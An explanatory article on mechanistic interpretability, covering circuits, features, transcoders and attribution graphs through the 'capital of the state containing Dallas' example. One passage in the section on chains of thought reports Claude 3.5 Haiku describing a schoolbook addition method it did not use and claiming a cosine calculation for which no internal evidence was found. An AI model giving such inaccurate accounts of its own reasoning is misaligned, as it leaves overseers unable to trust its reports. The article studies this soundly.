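# Circuits in language models and the Dallas-to-Austin example

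## Two-hop questions and what happens inside a language model

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to study how a language model arrives at an answer. Their model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, completes the sentence with "Austin". This is now the best-known example in research on circuits in language models. A circuit is a set of components inside a neural network, together with the connections through which they compute something.

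The prompt never mentions Texas, but most people would answer it in two steps, recalling first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ask whether Claude 3.5 Haiku performs these two steps internally or takes a "shortcut", perhaps because it memorised the completion from a similar sentence in its training data. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's account of the same research for general readers, describes the second possibility as a "regurgitating" model, which outputs "Austin" without connecting Dallas, Texas and Austin. Both kinds of model would answer this prompt with "Austin". They would differ on a question whose two facts both occur in the training data but never together, because a model that only memorises whole answers would have no stored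 answer to it.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that two-step reasoning and a shortcut coexist in this case. Understanding and testing this claim requires a rough picture of how the model works internally, which is the subject of mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this field to a programmer's attempt to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

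### From tokens to logits

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and produces new tokens one at a time. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public web tool for examining circuits, shows that Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google DeepMind, receives the Dallas prompt as eleven tokens: a marker for the start of the text, then "Fact", a colon, "The", "capital", "of", "the", "state", "containing", "Dallas" and "is".

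The model turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which is simply the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. For position *i* after *L* blocks of layers:

$$x_i^{L} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $x_i^0$ is the embedding, and $a_i^{\ell}$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers in block $\ell$. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it takes a linear projection of it and "writes" when it adds its result. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it, so an early layer could add something that stands for Texas and a much later layer could use it. An early contribution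 can also reach the output without any later layer acting on it.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads that run in parallel. A head first multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to get a "value" vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$. For each destination position *i*, it then forms a weighted sum of the value vectors, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Finally, it multiplies this sum by an output matrix to get $W_O r_i$ and adds the result to the stream at position *i*. The weights $A_{ij}$, called the attention pattern, determine how much position *i* draws on position *j*, and the model recomputes them for every prompt. In models of this kind, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so information can move from "capital" and "state" to "Dallas" but not in the other direction.

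Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform the information at each position separately. They consist of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function.

At the last position, the word "is", the model multiplies the finished vector by one more matrix, the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called its logit, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities. One run from the prompt to these scores is called a forward pass. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) give a simpler example, in which their 18-layer research model assigns a probability of 65% to "basketball" after the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

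Very small transformers show what plain retrieval looks like. A transformer with no layers goes directly from embedding to unembedding, and Elhage and colleagues point out that it can at best reproduce how often one token follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". With one attention layer and no MLP, a model can also learn what they call skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A changes the odds that C follows B. "Dallas … is Austin" fits that form. A head at "is" could attend back to "Dallas" and directly raise the logit for "Austin", without Texas appearing anywhere in the calculation. Larger models can also contain direct routes like this one, alongside much longer ones.

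### One forward pass and written chains of thought

A language model can also answer a question by writing out intermediate steps first, which researchers call a chain of thought. On the Dallas question, it might write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is" before "Austin". The model produces each token in a new forward pass that takes the earlier tokens as input. When it produces "Austin", "Texas" is already in the input, so the model only has to retrieve the capital of Texas.

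With the bare prompt, "Austin" is the first token the model produces, so any use of Texas has to take place between the embeddings and the logits of a single pass. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as the model reasoning "in its head", and much of the literature calls it "latent" reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) isolates latent reasoning by requiring models to answer without generating any intermediate result.

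Nobody can identify latent reasoning from the text, because the text is one word long and both explanations predict that word. Asking the model how it reached its answer does not help much, since its explanation is new text from further forward passes. In an arithmetic example from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one internal path that approximates the sum and another that determines its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of calculating them.

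The steps a model writes before its answer are sometimes a better guide to its computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, that matched the written reasoning. When another required the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of it. This second finding is weaker because Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the method could have missed the calculation.

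### Neurons, superposition and features

To look for a representation of Texas inside a forward pass, researchers need to choose a unit to examine. Neurons are the obvious candidate, and in image-recognition networks researchers found circuits of neurons that seemed to represent visual concepts. But neurons in language models are usually polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. Activity in such a neuron at the word "Dallas" is therefore poor evidence that the model is representing Texas.

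The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. For example, two neurons define a plane, which has room for three directions 120 degrees apart. If each direction represents a concept and the three concepts rarely occur together, the network can tell them apart, even though neither neuron is dedicated to a single concept. The residual stream is also crowded. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one.

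Researchers therefore work with features, which are units found by training an auxiliary network to imitate the model's layers. A feature often responds to one recognisable concept. Features are sparsely active, meaning that nearly all of them are at zero on any given text. The auxiliary network for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, and Ameisen and colleagues report that around a hundred are active at one token position. People label a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and checking which tokens' logits it raises.

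Lindsey and colleagues sort features roughly into input, abstract and output features, and the Dallas prompt has examples of each:

- **Input feature.** These represent tokens or other low-level properties of the text, and they are common in early layers. Four of the features on this prompt are most active on the exact word "capital".
- **Abstract feature.** These sit mostly in the middle layers and represent something more general than a word. One of them is active on text about law and government in the state of Texas. The researchers grouped it with features for other Texas topics, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin, because what they have in common here is Texas.
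- **Output feature.** These matter for the tokens they promote, and they are common in late layers. One is active on passages about landmarks in central Texas, but its strongest direct effect is to raise the logit for "Austin", so its label is "say Austin". A label of the form "say X" always means this sort of push towards the token X.

The feature groups have loose boundaries. Another of the "capital" features is active on questions about state capitals more generally, including a question in Chinese about the capital of Guangdong province, so it is much more abstract than a word detector. Some features are still polysemantic. On the Michael Jordan prompt, Ameisen and colleagues kept in their Michael Jordan group a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. Lindsey and colleagues say that the notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". The statement that a model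 "represents Texas" is therefore shorthand, meaning only that a group of units is active, that the texts that activate them most have to do with Texas, and that a person has judged this shared aspect to be what matters on this prompt.

### The notation for a two-hop question

Questions like the Dallas one are called two-hop questions because answering them takes two facts in a chain. Most papers on them, including *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), write a fact as a triplet (*e*, *r*, *e′*) of a source entity, a relation and a target entity, and form a two-hop question by joining two facts, (*e*₁, *r*₁, *e*₂) and (*e*₂, *r*₂, *e*₃). The running example in *Hopping Too Late* is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is".

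| Symbol | Role | Dallas prompt | "Imagine" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | source entity | Dallas | Imagine |
| *r*₁ | first relation | state containing | performer |
| *e*₂ | bridge entity | Texas | John Lennon |
| *r*₂ | second relation | capital | spouse |
| *e*₃ | answer | Austin | Yoko Ono |

With each relation written as a function, the question becomes $r_2(r_1(e_1)) = e_3$, or capital(state(Dallas)) = Austin. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) extends this to any number of hops with the rule $e_{i+1} = r_i(e_i)$. The prompt refers to the bridge entity by a description, here "the state containing Dallas", and not by name. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) calls this phrase the entity's descriptive mention.

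English states the hops in reverse order, so "capital" comes first even though the model uses it in the second hop. For this reason, Biran and colleagues focus on two token positions, the last token of the source entity (*e*₁) and the last token of the prompt, which are "Dallas" and "is" in this example. At "Dallas", the prompt has supplied both relations and the source entity, so the first hop can begin there. At "is", the model has to predict the answer.

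Since *e*₂ has no token, it can exist only as a pattern in the vectors between input and output. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies this pattern with its model's layer 5 output at the position of *r*₁. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), *e*₂ has to be the output of one memory lookup and then the input to the next, and a vector that suits the first role may not suit the second.

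A lookup retrieves a stored association between an input and an output, with no intermediate result. A shortcut is a route from the question to the answer that does not pass through the bridge entity, Texas. The two-step explanation of "Austin" also involves lookups, one from Dallas to Texas and one from Texas to Austin. Both explanations therefore rely on memory, but they differ on whether there is one retrieval or two, with the second depending on the result of the first.

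Researchers can screen for shortcuts by deleting part of the question. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* counts a shortcut as possible whenever a model can answer correctly from only part of the query, for example without *e*₁ or *r*₁. Biran and colleagues also give the model two shortened prompts, one that leaves out the song's title and one that leaves out the word "performer", and discard the test case if either still produces "Yoko Ono". Getting this answer without the title would suggest that the model just names someone popular, and getting it without "performer" would suggest a direct association between the song and the answer.

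The screen is useful but can err either way. A model that completes "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin" may still have gone through Texas. Conversely, a model might treat "capital of the state containing" as one relation that leads from cities straight to capitals. Biran and colleagues raise this possibility, and *Layer-Order Inversion* still describes it as unclear whether models split such questions into single hops or encode the combined relation. A model that uses the combined relation would need every word of the question and pass the screen, but would have no Texas step. To distinguish it from a two-step model, researchers have to find a representation of Texas inside the forward pass and show that "Austin" depends on it, because text about Dallas could activate Texas features by association without affecting the answer.

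## What a circuit is

The term "circuit" comes from research on networks that recognise images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of a neural network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted edges between them. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node produces an output, and an edge from node *u* to node *v* means that *v* takes *u*'s output as an input. The whole network is one large graph, and a circuit is a small part of it.

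The weight of an edge gives the strength and sign of the influence. Activity in *u* raises activity in *v* if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. If *u* and *v* are neurons in neighbouring layers, the weight is the number the network learned for that connection. A feature can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. For two directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ in neighbouring layers, with weight matrix $W$ between them, the edge weight is $n_1 W n_2^{T}$. In a transformer, features in distant layers also influence each other through the residual stream and the attention heads, which makes the calculation longer.

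Each edge is a causal claim, so experiments can refute it. Olah and colleagues say that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights.

In work on language models, the definition of a circuit usually also includes what the circuit does. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as a subgraph "responsible for some behavior", such as completing one type of sentence. Researchers who use this definition must first choose a behaviour and a way to score it, and can then check whether the circuit produces that behaviour.

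### From neurons to learned features

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and mostly used single neurons as nodes. One of their circuits detects curves. Simple curve detectors in an early layer feed more sophisticated ones in a later layer, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. The weights between an early and a late detector of the same orientation form a 5-by-5 grid, and the positive weights are arranged in the shape of the curve. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative. The researchers checked this account by setting all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and their version behaved much like the original.

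Polysemantic neurons make this kind of analysis difficult. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the single edge between them stands for 25 connections that researchers cannot examine separately.

Research on transformers started with larger nodes. Elhage and colleagues treated each attention head as a node and described a circuit of two heads that continues repeated text. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the next token should be "ley". At the first "ley", one head records that the previous token was "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds this record and copies "ley" to the output.

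Wang and colleagues traced a much larger circuit of heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Their task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit has 26 heads and works in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first one and record where it was.
2. At the final "to", other heads pick up this record and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
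3. The "name mover" heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues traced only attention, not the MLP layers, although the model could no longer do the task when they removed every MLP layer after the first.

A whole head is also a coarse unit, because it can play many unrelated roles in different texts. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that heads and neurons are too hard to interpret for many practical uses, so they build circuits from sparse features instead. In one application, a person judged which of a classifier's features were irrelevant to its task, and the classifier generalised better after the researchers removed them.

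MLP layers remained an obstacle, because the effect of one feature on another can pass through a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) replace each MLP layer with a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the layer with sparse features. Features in different layers then connect directly. Anthropic's work on the Dallas prompt uses a variant of this method, so the nodes in its circuits are learned features.

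In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out that such circuits hide computations that researchers only partly understand, so they may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model. Their team at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, about 999 in every 1,000 in the sparsest models. This allows a stricter definition of a circuit. A node is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single read from or write to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight in the model itself.

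One of these circuits closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. On average, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to reach the level of the best models.

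### Tests for a proposed circuit

A proposed circuit should produce the behaviour on its own (sufficiency), the behaviour should disappear without it (necessity), and the circuit should contain nothing superfluous (minimality). Minimality is useful because the entire model trivially meets the first two criteria for everything it does. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that minimality is independent of the other two.

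To run these tests, researchers switch off part of a network, which they call ablating it or knocking it out. Later nodes still take input from that part, so researchers have to replace its output with something. Zero is the simplest choice, but later nodes may depend on a unit's average activity, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros. They instead used average activity over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a head is handling a name but removes any information about which name occurs twice. Researchers can also copy in activity from a slightly altered prompt.

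Wang and colleagues score a circuit by turning off everything outside it and measuring the average difference between the logits for the right and wrong names. The full model scores 3.56, and their circuit comes within 0.46 of this, or 87% of the model's performance. They call this closeness faithfulness, and it measures sufficiency. Faithfulness alone can't identify the right circuit, because a smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model even though it lacked several groups of heads that the researchers had good reason to include.

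Later work turned the criteria into statistical tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, ask three things of a circuit:

- The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example.
- Once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network should be statistically independent of the full model's.
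- Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that researchers added at random.

They applied the tests to two circuits built by hand into a network and four that researchers had discovered in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Matches the model | Removal erases the ability | No unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | yes | yes | yes |
| Induction | no | yes | yes |
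| Completing Python documentation | no | no | yes |
| Choosing between two names | no | no | no |
| Choosing a later year | no | no | no |

The circuit of Wang and colleagues, in the fourth row, fails all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of its edges, and about half the edges of the circuit for choosing a later year, with little effect. The only two discovered circuits that passed any test come from toy transformers. A pass in the first two columns is limited evidence, because it means only that the test found no significant discrepancy, and the researchers did not measure how often the test would miss one.

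Even the two circuits that failed every test reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits, including random circuits that contained 90% of the model's edges. It seems fair to treat the three criteria as ideals that real circuits meet to different degrees.

### Why strict necessity fails

Suppose a model has two separate paths that can each produce the same answer. Knocking out one path doesn't change the answer, because the other still works. A strict necessity test would therefore reject each path on its own, even though the model uses both on every prompt. The two paths would pass only if tested together.

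Wang and colleagues use this case to motivate a criterion they call completeness. For every subset *K* of the circuit, they require the following difference to be small:

$$|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$$

In words, the circuit and the model should respond similarly to the same damage. If *C* contains just one of the two paths, taking *K* to be that path leaves an empty circuit on one side and a model that can still answer on the other, so the large difference exposes the missing path. They test minimality in a similar way. A node *v* counts as useful if removing it makes a difference after some other set *K* is already gone:

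$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\})) - F(C\setminus K)|$$

With *K* as the other path, each node's contribution becomes visible.

Trained models behave like this. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, took over the same function. The researchers included eight of these backup heads in the circuit, but it was still incomplete. A search for the worst cases found subsets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the model left their logit differences 3.09 apart, almost as much as the model's original logit difference.

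*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports the same phenomenon when models recall facts. When one attention layer is removed, another increases its effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found this "self-repair" on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. It usually restores only part of the lost effect, but the amount varies widely from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeds the original effect.

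The word "backup" suggests components that wait for a failure and then switch on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose a different explanation. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of its preference for the right verdict. Instead of simply deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it carries no information about the verdict, to −1, the value it would have on the opposite statement. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later unit *r* to the verdict and fitted a straight line:

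$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The units with negative slopes counteract the signal all the time, even in the undamaged model. When the signal weakens, they counteract it less, which looks like compensation. A component that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a jump. The evidence for this account comes mainly from one task and from units chosen because their outputs relate to truth or falsity, so the proportion of opposing units may differ in other tasks and units. But seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test in the circuit for choosing between names followed the same pattern.

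On either explanation, a knockout can understate what a component normally does. Even if a model still answered "Austin" to the Dallas prompt after researchers suppressed its Texas features, it might normally use those features alongside a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Shi and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, partial necessity, which requires only that removing the circuit do more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four discovered circuits pass when the random ones come from the rest of the network. But this measure can also mislead. When the researchers replaced the removed activity with activity from altered prompts, knocking out two of the circuits did more damage than knocking out the complete model. They conclude that knockouts alone are not enough to judge a circuit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) notes a related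 problem with tests that remove everything outside a circuit, which is that "outside" is hard to define, especially for a single component.

### Readable concepts and shared causes

Some findings resemble a circuit but lack the causal connections that define one. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a concept from a model's internal activity. If a probe can detect from the residual stream that a prompt concerns Texas, the information is present there, but later layers may never use it. Labels taken from the weights can have a similar problem. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose outputs clearly raise or lower the logits of words for truth or falsity, but some of these units had no effect on the model's verdict, and others pushed against it.

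Two features can also be active together because they share a cause. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur texture detector and a dog body detector, which could be highly correlated but are importantly different features. Photographs of dogs would activate both even if no edge connected them. To find out whether there is an edge, researchers have to change one feature and see whether the other responds.

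Ameisen and colleagues found that features which are never active together can still have large weights between them. They call this interference, and it occurs because millions of features communicate through the same residual stream, so nearly all of them end up with some connection. These weights have no effect on what the model does, so identifying a circuit requires both a connection and evidence that the model uses it.

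### One prompt or a general mechanism

A circuit that researchers trace on one prompt may not describe what the model does on other prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text might show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether in some texts the Polish feature is active and the later one is not.

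Transcoders let researchers separate what matters on a particular prompt from how features are connected in general. An earlier feature's influence on a later one at the same token is its activity, which varies by prompt, multiplied by a fixed number that comes from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues identified a surname feature in GPT-2 small from the weights alone. The tokens that would activate it most directly include "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

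The fixed numbers are hard to use on their own because of interference. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many had no clear relation to games. The list became much easier to interpret after they weighted each connection by how often its two features were active together, but this correction depends heavily on the texts used to compute it. They therefore mostly study single prompts.

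Even when a connection is known exactly, its weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, according to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). The main components of the circuit for closing strings have 41 edges to the rest of the network, 9 of which are used for this task.

The best evidence that a circuit is general is that it correctly predicts how the model behaves on new inputs. Gao and colleagues found a circuit that determines whether a model closes one bracket or two at the end of a Python list. The circuit estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

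### The Michael Jordan example

Completing the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" requires only one fact. The circuit that Ameisen and colleagues traced in their 18-layer model has two main paths to the answer, "basketball".

One path starts at the words "plays" and "sport". It activates features for sport in general and features that push the model to name a sport, which raise the logits for basketball, football and other sports. The other path starts at the name "Michael Jordan". Features for Jordan, grouped with some for other celebrities, activate features related to basketball, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football". Both starting points also connect directly to the output through attention heads, without involving any further MLP features.

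Ameisen and colleagues tested this structure by suppressing groups of features. Suppressing either the sport group or the Michael Jordan group had a large effect on the logit for "basketball", but a comparatively small effect on the other group. Suppressing the basketball features in the middle of the name path also had a large effect on the logit. These results are what one would expect from two parallel paths that meet at the output. The paths may be less separate than they look, because the researchers held attention patterns fixed and so would not have seen any influence one group has on the other by changing where the model attends.

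These parallel paths differ from the backup heads in GPT-2, which could largely make up for the loss of the name movers. Each path contributes something different to the answer, and losing either one makes the answer worse.

The circuit also differs from a chain of inferences. Retrieving a fact about Jordan doesn't depend on first working out anything about sport in general, or the other way round. Gao and colleagues did find a chain in one of their sparse models, in a task where the model has to track whether a Python variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place in the code where its value appears. A later head uses the copied name to find that place and copies the value's type to the end of the prompt. The later head depends on the earlier one because it can't locate the value without the copied name.

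The Dallas prompt could in principle work either way. Features for "Dallas" and features for "capital" might each raise the logit for "Austin" independently, as the name and the sport do for "basketball". Finding Texas features between the input and the output would not rule this out, since the Michael Jordan circuit also has intermediate features, even though its question involves no intermediate fact. The two-step explanation holds only if the Texas features depend on "Dallas" and the output "Austin" depends on the Texas features.

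## How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen and colleagues measure how features depend on each other by building an attribution graph, which maps how much each feature active on a single prompt contributes to later features and to the output. They train a transcoder for the model's MLP layers, adjust it to match the model exactly on that prompt, calculate the contributions, and discard those that matter least.

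### Transcoders

Sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for finding features, reconstruct the same activity that they take as input. The nonlinear neurons of an MLP layer therefore still lie between one set of features and the next. A transcoder instead predicts the layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. The version of Dunefsky and colleagues works in two steps:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

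Here *x* is the input to the MLP layer, *z* is the list of feature activations, and $\hat{m}$ is the prediction of the layer's output *m*. The terms $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature's encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, determines how active the feature is on a given input. The feature's contribution to $\hat{m}$ is its activation multiplied by its decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$.

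Training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the real output, plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty pushes most activations to zero. A transcoder also has far more features than the input has dimensions, often at least 32 times as many, according to the paper on the circuit-tracing library behind Neuronpedia's tool. This leaves room for a separate feature for each concept.

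Dunefsky and colleagues checked whether transcoder features are as easy to interpret as those of a sparse autoencoder. They looked at 50 random features of each kind from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The activations of the features at layer ℓ are:

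$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right)$$

The reconstruction of that layer's MLP output adds up contributions from the features of all layers so far:

$$\hat{m}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,z^{\ell'}$$

A feature at layer 3 of an 18-layer model therefore has 16 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18.

JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. A feature's input before the threshold is applied is called its pre-activation. JumpReLU leaves the pre-activation unchanged if it is above the threshold and sets it to zero if it is below (*Gemma Scope*, 2024). With a threshold of 2, a pre-activation of 1.9 gives an activation of 0, and a pre-activation of 2.1 gives an activation of 2.1. According to *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU to sparse autoencoders, this separates determining whether a feature is active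 from estimating how active it is.

The quantity that training minimises has two parts:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\|\hat{m}^{\ell}-m^{\ell}\right\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tanh\left(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,z_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, summed over all *L* layers. The second is the sparsity penalty, summed over the *N* features of each layer. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so an active feature adds at most λ to the penalty, however strong its activation. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than a plain sum of activations would be. The factor $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the combined length of the feature's decoder vectors. Without it, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The researchers choose λ and *c* by hand, and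 a larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

The main benefit of cross-layer features is shorter paths. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information to keep it legible. Ordinary transcoders, which each cover one layer, use a new feature for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1. Cross-layer features shortened the average path from the prompt to the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

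The cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read, but it can hide real steps. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the city and country features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. It could also omit similar reinforcement between Dallas and Texas features, so one edge between them may not correspond to one step in the model.

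Cross-layer transcoders also need many more decoder vectors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100 processor, and that one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours. Other research groups can train smaller ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports training one with about 65,000 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100s.

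Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders of several sizes for Claude 3.5 Haiku and for their 18-layer research model. The largest ones compare as follows:

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 18-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Features across all layers | 30 million | 10 million |
| Average number active per token | 235 | 88 |
| Normalised reconstruction error | 21.7% | about 11.5% |
| Training tokens | about 16 billion | about 3 billion |

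On average, only about one in 128,000 of the Haiku features is active at a given token, which makes it feasible to examine the active ones. But the reconstruction error is almost twice that of the smaller model, so the features leave out a substantial part of what Haiku's MLP layers compute.

### The replacement model and its local version

The researchers build the replacement model by replacing the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction and leaving everything else, including attention, running as usual. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activity, but in the replacement model it also receives inputs altered by its own earlier reconstructions. Small errors in early layers can therefore grow in later ones.

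Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the two agreed on 50% of prompts. The test included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easiest cases. The 50% figure applies to the 18-layer model, not to Claude 3.5 Haiku, though it is sometimes associated with the method in general.

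A replacement that chooses a different token half the time isn't accurate enough for studying a single prompt. The researchers therefore make a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model once, record its activity, and change the replacement model in three ways:

1. **Error terms.** At every layer and token position, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction, $m^{\ell}-\hat{m}^{\ell}$. This difference is a fixed vector for the prompt.
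2. **Attention patterns.** They copy the attention weights from the original run and treat them as constants.
3. **Normalisation.** Before a layer reads from the residual stream, a transformer rescales the vector by dividing it by a measure of its size. The researchers keep these denominators fixed at their original values too.

On this prompt, all activations and logits of the local replacement model now match those of the original exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the exact match holds only under these conditions. The match is also guaranteed by construction, since a transcoder with useless features would simply have larger error terms to make up for its failures. The match alone is therefore no evidence that the features reflect the model's own steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function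 at one point and can diverge from it further away. Experiments are needed to test whether the two models respond in the same way to changes.

The second and third changes make the effects between features linear, so doubling a feature's activation doubles its direct effect on later features. In the original model, a change at "Dallas" could affect both how much the last position, "is", attends to "Dallas" and what information it receives from there. With fixed attention patterns, only the second effect remains, and that information is only multiplied by fixed matrices. Fixing the denominators makes the rescaling linear too, and the transcoder has already replaced the nonlinear neurons, so the only nonlinearity left is in the features' own thresholds.

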